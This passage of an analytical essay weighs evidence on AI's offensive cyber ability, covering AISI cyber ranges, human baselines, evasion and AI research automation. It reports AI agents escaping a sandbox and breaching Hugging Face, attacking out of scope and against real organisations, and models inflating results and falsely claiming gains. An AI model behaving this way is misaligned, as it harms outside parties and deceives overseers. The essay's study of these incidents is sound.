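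US agencies had mentioned the discoveries three days earlier but differed in how they described the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA), in a notice it issued alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both assessments could be right if the attacks are still too expensive for most people but are affordable for a government or likely to become cheaper.

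If AI found serious weaknesses in the algorithms that protect the internet, largely by itself, that would be better evidence that it is superhuman than finding any number of old software flaws. These algorithms are among the most heavily studied objects in security, so AI would have done something that the world's academic cryptographers had tried and failed to do. Two companies succeeded separately, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

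But the statement omits the details most needed to judge the discoveries. It credits researchers who were testing models and doesn't explain how much of the work the models did. A "weakness" could be anything from a practical attack to a modest speed-up like the one against AES, although companies wouldn't normally bring forward an expensive migration by years for a modest speed-up. People outside government also can't be sure that the discoveries are new to humans. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, well over a decade before academics published it around 1990.

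### AI and the best flaw finders

The closest thing to a contest between AI and people is still XBOW's place on the HackerOne leaderboard, which rewards quantity. Nobody has given the best human researchers and the best models the same unfamiliar program, the same budget and a few weeks to search it. How they compare at finding difficult flaws is therefore unknown, though AI's lead in the number of flaws found must be very large.

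AI is also much cheaper per finding. The OpenBSD runs and the Linux project both cost hundreds of dollars per flaw, not counting the cost of checking the results. The HAWK and AES attacks cost about $100,000 each, roughly a year's pay for a professional earning $49 an hour. Many specialists could spend a year on either algorithm and find nothing, but Anthropic's figure also excludes any projects that failed.

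AI systems find a wider range of flaws than the famous examples suggest. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify, but Anthropic's published list also includes ways to bypass a login, read a private database and forge a certificate. Irregular found that results are weaker against well-defended targets.

Reliability matters most in reporting and repairing flaws. AI has shown that it is fast and useful at this work, but not that it is better than a good maintainer.

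None of these projects tested robustness, because the flaws were honest mistakes that nobody had tried to hide from an AI reviewer. A spy who wanted to slip a flaw into a popular program could now run the leading models on the altered code first and keep rewriting it until none of them detected the flaw.

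## Judging attacks on whole networks

Attacking a whole network takes many steps, from breaking into the first machine to reaching the one that holds what the attacker wants. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can waste hours of good work.

Recovering from errors is very important in long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attack, the agent finishes only 19% of its attempts (0.95^32). If it notices its mistakes and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, a step fails for good only 0.25% of the time, and the agent finishes 92% of its attempts.

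On a real network, every extra attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. A good attacker has to know when to keep trying and when to stay quiet, but most tests of AI measure only persistence.

### Two networks with a planted route

The builders of AISI's first cyber ranges planted a chain of weaknesses in each one for the model to find. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. This estimate doesn't show what share of experts would finish.

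In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and was the first model to do so.

The rise from three to six could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. A small improvement could also explain it. If every step of The Last Ones were equally hard and the model couldn't retry any, its success rate per step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had finished it.

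A planted route has the same drawback as a contest problem, because somebody made sure there was an answer. AISI's next big test had no guaranteed answer.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose designers had considered likely threats, put the design through a security review and planted no route to compromise.

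The network has separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details and no internet access. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area but gave no advice on how to do it.

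These are the results for all three ranges:

| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

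GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault ended early. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that this compares passing a test with building one, not AI attackers with human attackers.

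According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models formed theories about the protected services and ran experiments to test them. They also combined findings from different machines and made new tools or fixed broken ones. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is much closer to research than to working through a list of known tricks, so patience alone doesn't easily explain their success.

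Sol's failures and Astra's perfect record probably exaggerate the difference in their abilities, though. In a long attack, a moderate improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. An agent that succeeds at each step 85% of the time would finish a 32-step attack about 0.6% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.5% of the time would finish it 85% of the time. On Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-6 Astra had a big lead over Sol, but the gap was much smaller than the difference between solving everything and solving nothing. AISI also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

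### What 12 successes in 12 runs show

A perfect record doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, it wins all 12 with probability p^12. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 76% for GPT-6 Astra, based on the latter's 11 completed runs. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would have lowered its bound to 66%, but the run shouldn't count against the model because the test equipment was at fault.

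Either way, the models were very reliable on this network. But repeating a test on one network can't show how a model would do on others, and it can't correct a mistake that affected every run, such as the one in Zero Energy.

A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can get from a foothold to control of a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

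AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, one condition of which is a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The setup error makes that less clear, because the models could skip part of the beginning. But they still completed the later stages, which hardened networks are supposed to make difficult. Many companies assume that an intruder will eventually get a foothold, perhaps because an employee opens a malicious attachment, and rely on internal protections to limit the damage. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

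Other differences from a real company make the result harder to interpret. AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Both probably made the attack easier. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. These would give an attacker more to search, but also more ways in.

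AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could raise them. That's fair for the models' ability on this range, but the same models could do worse on a network with people watching for attacks.

### Whether the expert review was a human baseline

Nobody planted a route through Zero Energy, so the models found one that its designers hadn't intended. That doesn't necessarily mean AI beat the experts who built and reviewed the network. Those experts included SpecterOps, which specialises in this kind of work, and the NCSC, one of the most experienced defensive agencies in the world.

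But even if the reviewers looked for a complete route and found none, they weren't doing the same task as the models. A design review examines how a network is supposed to work, while the models could run thousands of commands on the finished network and adjust to the results. The models also benefited from a mistake in the finished network that wasn't part of the design. To call the review a human baseline, one would have to know how long the reviewers searched, what access they had and whether they were trying to find a route.

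To get a proper baseline, AISI could hire several leading teams of attackers, give them the same starting position and goal, forbid AI agents, and let them work for a week or two, though this would be expensive. It seems possible that none of the teams would succeed, which would make Astra's 12 successes excellent evidence of superhuman skill. It also seems possible that most of them would succeed in two days, in which case the result would mainly show that Astra is fast and cheap.

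### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

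It says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards, but that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. It tells organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days.

This reading is sensible and more careful than most headlines, but it is a judgement about risk. Ordinary human criminals can often break into a network that doesn't meet basic standards too, so the NCSC's warning would make sense even if AI were no better at it than they are.

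The agency also expects models that anyone can download to reach a comparable level during 2027. Safeguards will matter less then, because people can remove them from a model that runs on their own computers.

### People and agents on a real network

The best direct comparison between AI and people is still a 2025 trial by Lin and colleagues, a team led by Stanford researchers. They tested both on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Because it was a working network, it had the clutter and neglect that simulated networks lack.

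The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS was good at searching systematically, but it raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs with graphical interfaces. Agents with ordinary scaffolds did worse than most of the professionals.

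The ten professionals weren't a random sample of their profession, and the trial didn't deliberately recruit the world's best. If they had been a random sample, beating nine of them would mean that ARTEMIS was better than between 55% and nearly 100% of professionals (a 95% confidence interval). The trial also lasted hours, while a commercial test often takes a week or more, and a shorter trial favours a system that can work on many things at once.

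The trial also didn't test stealth. The university's IT staff knew about it and allowed suspicious activity that they would normally have stopped. The score rewarded people and agents for finding and demonstrating flaws, so entrants lost no points for being easy to detect.

ARTEMIS used models from 2025, and the same scaffold would probably do much better with GPT-6.2 Astra. It may not need to improve much to beat the top professional. These are guesses until somebody reruns the trial.

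A more recent test suggests that the scaffold, the software around a model, may matter as much as the model itself. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). A cheap scaffold then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Booz Allen scored the models from network traffic and machine logs rather than the models' own reports, which are a common source of error.

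On ExploitBench, by contrast, the scaffold made little difference. This may be because writing an exploit involves one difficult problem, while attacking a network requires the agent to remember dozens of machines, accounts and failed attempts, which software can help with. So a model may fail to complete a network attack only because its scaffold keeps poor records.

### Staying unseen

Irregular uses small, self-contained tasks to test some of the skills in a network attack separately. It reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra made large gains over Sol in finding and exploiting flaws, but its score on evasion, or avoiding detection, rose only from 51% to 52%.

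Results on these evasion tasks don't translate directly into a chance of detection on a real network. Still, stealth is difficult because the risk accumulates with each command. If each command had only a 1% chance of alerting someone, an intruder who ran 300 commands would have about a 5% chance of remaining unnoticed (0.99^300). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, which suggests it ran many commands. The experiments and repeated attempts that made it so effective there might also get it detected on a real network.

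There are two reasons not to rely on this. Zero Energy did not penalise models for noise, so their behaviour there may not show how quiet they could be. And detection is useful only if someone acts on it in time. An attack that began at 6 p.m. and took the median 15.4 hours would finish at about 9:24 the next morning, and the fastest run would have finished before midnight. A company whose security staff work only office hours could lose its data even if it recorded the whole attack.

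### AI as the defender

Much less is known about how AI compares with people at detecting and removing intruders. The closest thing to a human baseline is the collegiate contest of April 2026, where the all-AI team came seventh of eleven. That result is far from superhuman, since students are not the best defenders in the world, but the models are now several months old.

A good test would have to measure how many intrusions the system catches, how many innocent employees it locks out, and how quickly it restores normal service. If the test measured only intrusions caught, a system could get a perfect score by disconnecting everything, which would also stop employees from working.

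Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that this asymmetry will make AI more useful to attackers than to defenders, at least for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a server by mistake, but if a hospital's agent does so, patients may suffer. The hospital will therefore want a person to approve each drastic step, and that person may be asleep when the agent needs approval.

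So AI could help attackers more even if it were equally skilled at attack and defence. Chismon's argument is about how freely each side can use AI, and it isn't evidence that AI is worse at spotting intruders.

### Keeping to the assignment

A professional who tests a company's security agrees in advance which systems are in scope for attack. A tester who broke into a supplier because it was the easiest way to reach the company would lose the job and might go to prison, however clever the attack was.

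In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target gets from someone else, so it can harm everyone who uses that software. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts such findings with OpenAI's description of Astra as better at "respecting task boundaries". Both could be accurate if Astra is more careful in ordinary work but less careful when its task is to attack something.

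Going outside the agreed scope doesn't clearly count against a claim of superhuman skill. Criminals don't care about scope, and an agent that finds a way in through a supplier has shown more ability to attack. But it makes comparisons unfair, because people who follow the rules give up routes that the agent uses. It also means that an agent can attack better than most professionals and still be a much worse employee, since clients pay testers for restraint as well as skill.

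The problem also occurs outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. Some of the agents being tested had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters, as it often does to find out what models can do.

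### Break-ins outside the laboratory

The best-known case is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had admitted its models broke in during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

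The incident resolves one doubt about cyber ranges, because Hugging Face is a real company whose network nobody had arranged for a test. It shows that AI agents can break into such a company without a person directing them. But human criminals do this all the time, and we can't know how 700 people, or a small skilled team, would have done against the same target. The incident is impressive evidence of the agents' ability, but even better evidence of their bad judgement, because they attacked an outside company over a question about their own test.

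Most of the other cases that summer were less sophisticated. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as using exposed login details.

Criminals' use of AI looks similar. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none exploited a new kind of weakness, and the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. But many of the attackers used cheap models that anyone can download, so their results don't show what the best models could do.

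### Comparing AI with the best intruders

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the case. Zero Energy has results for three models but none for people. The ARTEMIS trial includes people, but its agents are now out of date. Without human results on the harder network, nobody can calculate the gap between models and people, which could be anything from a narrow deficit to a huge lead for the models.

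Breadth is also hard to establish from so few networks. If Zero Energy were a random choice from all similarly hardened networks, success on it would give a lower bound of only 5% for the share of such networks that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over. The calculation is the same as for the 12 runs, but with one network in place of 12 runs (0.05^1). The true share is probably much higher, because Astra solved this network consistently and does well on other kinds of security work. To raise the bound to 78%, AISI would have to test Astra on 12 different networks, including some with cloud services, and Astra would have to take over all of them.

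AI does best on reliability and cost. The median cost of $168 would pay for about three and a half hours of a professional's time at the $49 an hour that Alias Robotics assumed. An expert would need about 20 hours, or $980, for The Last Ones, a much easier network. Even if the best people could solve Zero Energy every time, they probably couldn't do it for less than Astra. At that price, an attacker can also try hundreds of companies and accept failure at most of them. But on a watched network the first failure may end the attack, so a success rate measured on an unwatched range would be too high.

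Nobody on these ranges fought back, so the models' robustness to active defence remains untested. Defenders have long exposed human intruders with decoys, such as a fake administrator account that no honest employee would use. An agent that explores a network thoroughly and tries everything it finds might be especially easy to catch this way, or it might recognise decoys better than people do. AISI could test this by adding decoys to Zero Energy and ending the run as soon as the model uses one.

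## Telling a superhuman skill from general capability

If AI becomes better than the best people at some kind of security work, how much we can conclude about AI in general depends partly on how the system got the skill.

### A chess engine and a general model

Stockfish can beat every human chess player, but it can't do anything else. Its developers built it to search and judge chess positions, so making it stronger doesn't make it better at other work. Its skill at chess is therefore no reason to raise an estimate of AI's ability in medicine.

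Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, and Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues say its hacking skills were a by-product of wider gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same gains made it better at repairing flaws. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees GPT-5.5's skill in much the same way.

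These two origins lead to different predictions. If Anthropic had built a system specialized for hacking, as Stockfish is for chess, its model wouldn't have improved at mathematics, and rivals would have needed their own hacking project to catch up. If the skill came from general improvements, other abilities should have risen at about the same time, and rivals with similarly capable models should soon have had the skill too, whether or not they wanted it.

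The events of spring 2026 fit general improvement much better. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that Mythos scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. That is about as high as the test can measure. Anthropic reported that Mythos scored 97.6% on the problems of the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6.

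Rival companies also caught up quickly. On AISI's hardest contest-style tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and the early version of Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also close to each other, at 52.4% and 48.6%. Such close scores in both pairs would be a surprising coincidence if each company had relied on a separate hacking project.

But "not explicitly trained" is Anthropic's own description, and it doesn't rule out training on closely related work. A model that practises finding bugs in programs is learning much of what it needs to find security flaws, so the skill may have come from general training that was similar to security work. General training is also a less complete explanation for the newest models, because OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber specifically for security.

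### How closely cyber scores follow general scores

Models' cyber scores almost certainly correlate strongly with their scores on general benchmarks, but the correlation wouldn't show much, because both kinds of score rise with each generation of models. The heights of two unrelated children also correlate as they grow.

A better test is whether a model is as far ahead of the trend in general capability as it is in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. If the model was also seven months ahead on Epoch AI's general index, general improvement could explain the whole lead. If it was only two months ahead, the other five months would need another explanation, such as training data with a lot of security work.

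Another test is to compare models with equal general scores. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the general index in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If general ability largely determines hacking ability, Opus 5.5 should also be able to take over AISI's Zero Energy network with the same budget and starting position.

The pace of progress gives some evidence on whether AI's cyber skill is separate from its general capability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7, a speed-up of 1.7 times, which is within that range.

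Those factors are similar, but they cover different periods. AISI's 4.7-month figure covers progress since late 2024, and most of that time falls in METR's slower period, so progress in hacking may have sped up first. General improvement is probably the main cause of AI's hacking skill, but that skill may also have had an extra boost of unknown size.

### Why hacking suits AI

That boost may come partly from hacking being unusually easy to practise. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. This works best when scoring is automatic, failure has few consequences and there are plenty of tasks.

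Automatic scoring matters because it makes rare successes quick to find. Suppose a model solves 1% of its practice tasks. In 10,000 attempts it succeeds about 100 times, and a program can pick out those successes in minutes. If an expert needed an hour to judge each attempt, finding them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

Hacking has all three advantages. A program can check the result, and a failed attempt on a private copy uses only some computing time. Tasks are plentiful because every old flaw can be turned into one. CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index, has 1,507 tasks. Companies can also plant new flaws in working programs to create more.

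Most work has fewer of these advantages:

| Work | How to tell whether it succeeded | Cost of a failed attempt | Supply of practice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits | A program checks in seconds | A little computing | Thousands of old flaws, plus planted ones |
| Proving theorems | A program checks, if the proof is in a formal language | A little computing | Known theorems and variations on them |
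| Inventing a way to train AI | Slow experiments whose results vary by chance | Up to thousands of dollars | Published methods, which the model may already know |
| Running a hospital | People judge, sometimes years later | Harm to patients | Incomplete records of past decisions |

The same pattern appears within security, where agents have had more trouble with web flaws that depend on what an application was meant to do than with exploits that a program can verify.

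Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, propose a related explanation for why AI is so much better at some things than others. They argue that models get little training signal for mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, such as monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy and reading social situations. For instance, a finished exploit shows what worked, but not how its author knew to abandon the approaches that didn't. Mineault and colleagues also think current benchmarks hardly measure these functions, which would make AI look more complete than it is.

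### AI research as a harder test

AI research is a good comparison with hacking. It uses many of the same coding skills, and AI companies are eager to automate it, so a lack of interest can't explain poor results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method. The goal was to improve on a strong existing method by as much as SDPO had. SDPO is a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

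On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training a lot, and the figure was only 15% with running time equalised and out-of-scope gains removed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all, although the model claimed it had.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so if identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even though nothing has improved. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

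The models also had difficulty implementing the idea. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

The 15% doesn't mean that Sol has 15% of a researcher's ability, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. A fair human baseline would include the many researchers who spend 3,000 hours of computing on a new idea and get no useful result. The test also covers only one invention, and the next one might be easier or harder for AI.

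AI has done much better at research when it could get a quick score and try many ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a system automatically tested ideas from language models and used the results to choose what to try next. It found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable set a record for training a small image classifier quickly. Fable introduced new ideas, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly adjusted existing settings, such as training length.

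These successes don't contradict Epoch AI's result, because beating a standard method is easier than matching a strong new one. But Epoch AI's test also had a numerical score, so having one doesn't guarantee success. When each measurement is slow and noisy, a researcher has to choose experiments well, and simply running many of them helps less.

### Real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures from its own research cover a wider range of work. In October its agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

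The time-horizon formula allows a rough comparison of these rates with hacking. If tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the curve through October's two rates has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, and the curve for March has one of about 50 minutes. This implies a doubling time of roughly five months, close to AISI's 4.7 months for hacking.

The level is much lower, though. In the spring, Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's longest hacking tasks, one of which takes a person 12 hours. The same curves also put OpenAI's 80% horizon at only 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These figures are much less reliable because they are far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, but they suggest that agents can now do longer tasks without having become much more dependable on short ones.

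Some of the gap between hacking and research comes from differences in the tasks. AISI's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or depend on information the agent doesn't have. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the progress.

Success rates also vary widely by type of work, and ease of checking doesn't fully explain why. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Yet a program can measure whether such code is correct and fast. Perhaps agents struggle with it because it has to fit a large private codebase and unusual hardware.

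In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It described the intern as able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because the announcement claims success on only some long tasks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

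### The argument about open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified answers. They accept that AI has improved rapidly on such tasks but see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

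A rejected paper is informative because research consists largely of decisions that no program can score, such as whether a question is worth asking or whether a surprising result is an error. An agent could do all the programming well and still write a paper that isn't worth publishing.

However, a round of rejections can show only that there is a gap. To show that it is growing, someone would have to repeat the trials with several generations of models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. OpenAI's figures suggest that AI is also improving quickly at messier work, but the gap could widen even while both kinds of performance rise.

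### Proofs of open problems

AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it hard to argue that these systems can't have original ideas. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. This widely used conjecture held that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's version of the refutation with no human input. OpenAI's AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of finding approximate solutions to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

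These results have a better human baseline than almost any result in cybersecurity. Leading experts had tried to answer the same questions for years and had published their partial results, but no expert team has tried to break into Zero Energy under the models' conditions.

The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI is exceptional only at hacking. They are much weaker evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' argument, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and people had already chosen the problems. Mathematics shows that checkable work can demand great originality, but not how well AI would do when success is hard to judge.

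### Hacking as an early sign

Some people see superhuman hacking as an early sign of superhuman ability in general. Their best argument is that nobody had to design the skill. If better coding, reasoning and autonomy were enough to produce elite hacking as a by-product, they should produce other skills too. Hacking may have come first only because it is easy to practise and measure.

The other part of the argument is that AI speeds up its own development. METR's report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, attributes most of the recent acceleration in capabilities to AI doing AI research and identifies no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away. On this view, AI's remaining weaknesses in some fields hardly matter, because much better AI researchers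 would soon remove them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so a forecaster who waits for clear proof may get it late.

This argument is serious, but it depends on AI becoming good at the parts of research it has so far done badly. AI can double the speed of research by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction. To do research without people, AI would need good judgement about what to try, and it showed little of that judgement in the SDPO test.

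### Hacking as a local peak

Others think AI is far better at hacking than at most work and will remain so for some time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the task lengths predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the actual ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

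Tests on ordinary office work support this position. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the October verdict on whether AI could automate that work was "not yet". In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its general index. Most people would find drafting an article far easier than writing a browser exploit, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

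The weakness of the local-peak position is that AI keeps coming to excel at more kinds of work. These now include the hardest problems in mathematics, and AI's success rates on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. More accurately, AI is far ahead of humans at work that is easy to check and is catching up elsewhere at an uncertain speed. That may not be reassuring, because a lot of valuable work is easy to check or could become so with the right tests.

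### Doubts about "general"

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are using a confused standard. They say human intelligence isn't general, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI has become as general as a person. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him. People consider him good at chess because they compare him with other people. The authors see humans as specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival, who think they are general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

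Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

Some researchers want a definition of advanced AI to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and argue that the popular ones fail. No finite system can achieve skill at every possible task. A definition that covers only what people do is inconsistent because it isn't truly general. OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is hard to measure because it would need an ever-growing list of tests.

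Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which means AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. By that measure, the main question about a system with superhuman hacking results is how long it would need to become equally good at something unrelated, and the hacking results don't answer that. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview doesn't answer it either, because Anthropic trained a new model and neither model taught itself to hack while in use.

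Speed of learning is useful to measure, but the proposal requires AI to be able to exceed people at any task they can do. Nobody could confirm this without the human baselines that the paper proposes moving away from. The proposal also doesn't specify how to decide which tasks are useful.

The paper's argument for specialisation doesn't fit hacking well either. It argues that a system with limited resources does best by concentrating on a few tasks, so an AI that predicts protein structures shouldn't also fold laundry. It cites a theorem that no single method works best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while real jobs have a lot in common. In Mythos Preview, coding, reasoning and hacking seem to have improved together, without a trade-off between them. The paper does accept that learning several tasks can help when they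 share a structure, which probably happened here.

The criticism of the word "general" is still a good reason to replace it with a list of tasks. People who hold the other two positions would continue to disagree after this change, because they make different predictions about when AI will meet Epoch AI's employee standard or write a paper that experts accept.

### What a forecaster can infer

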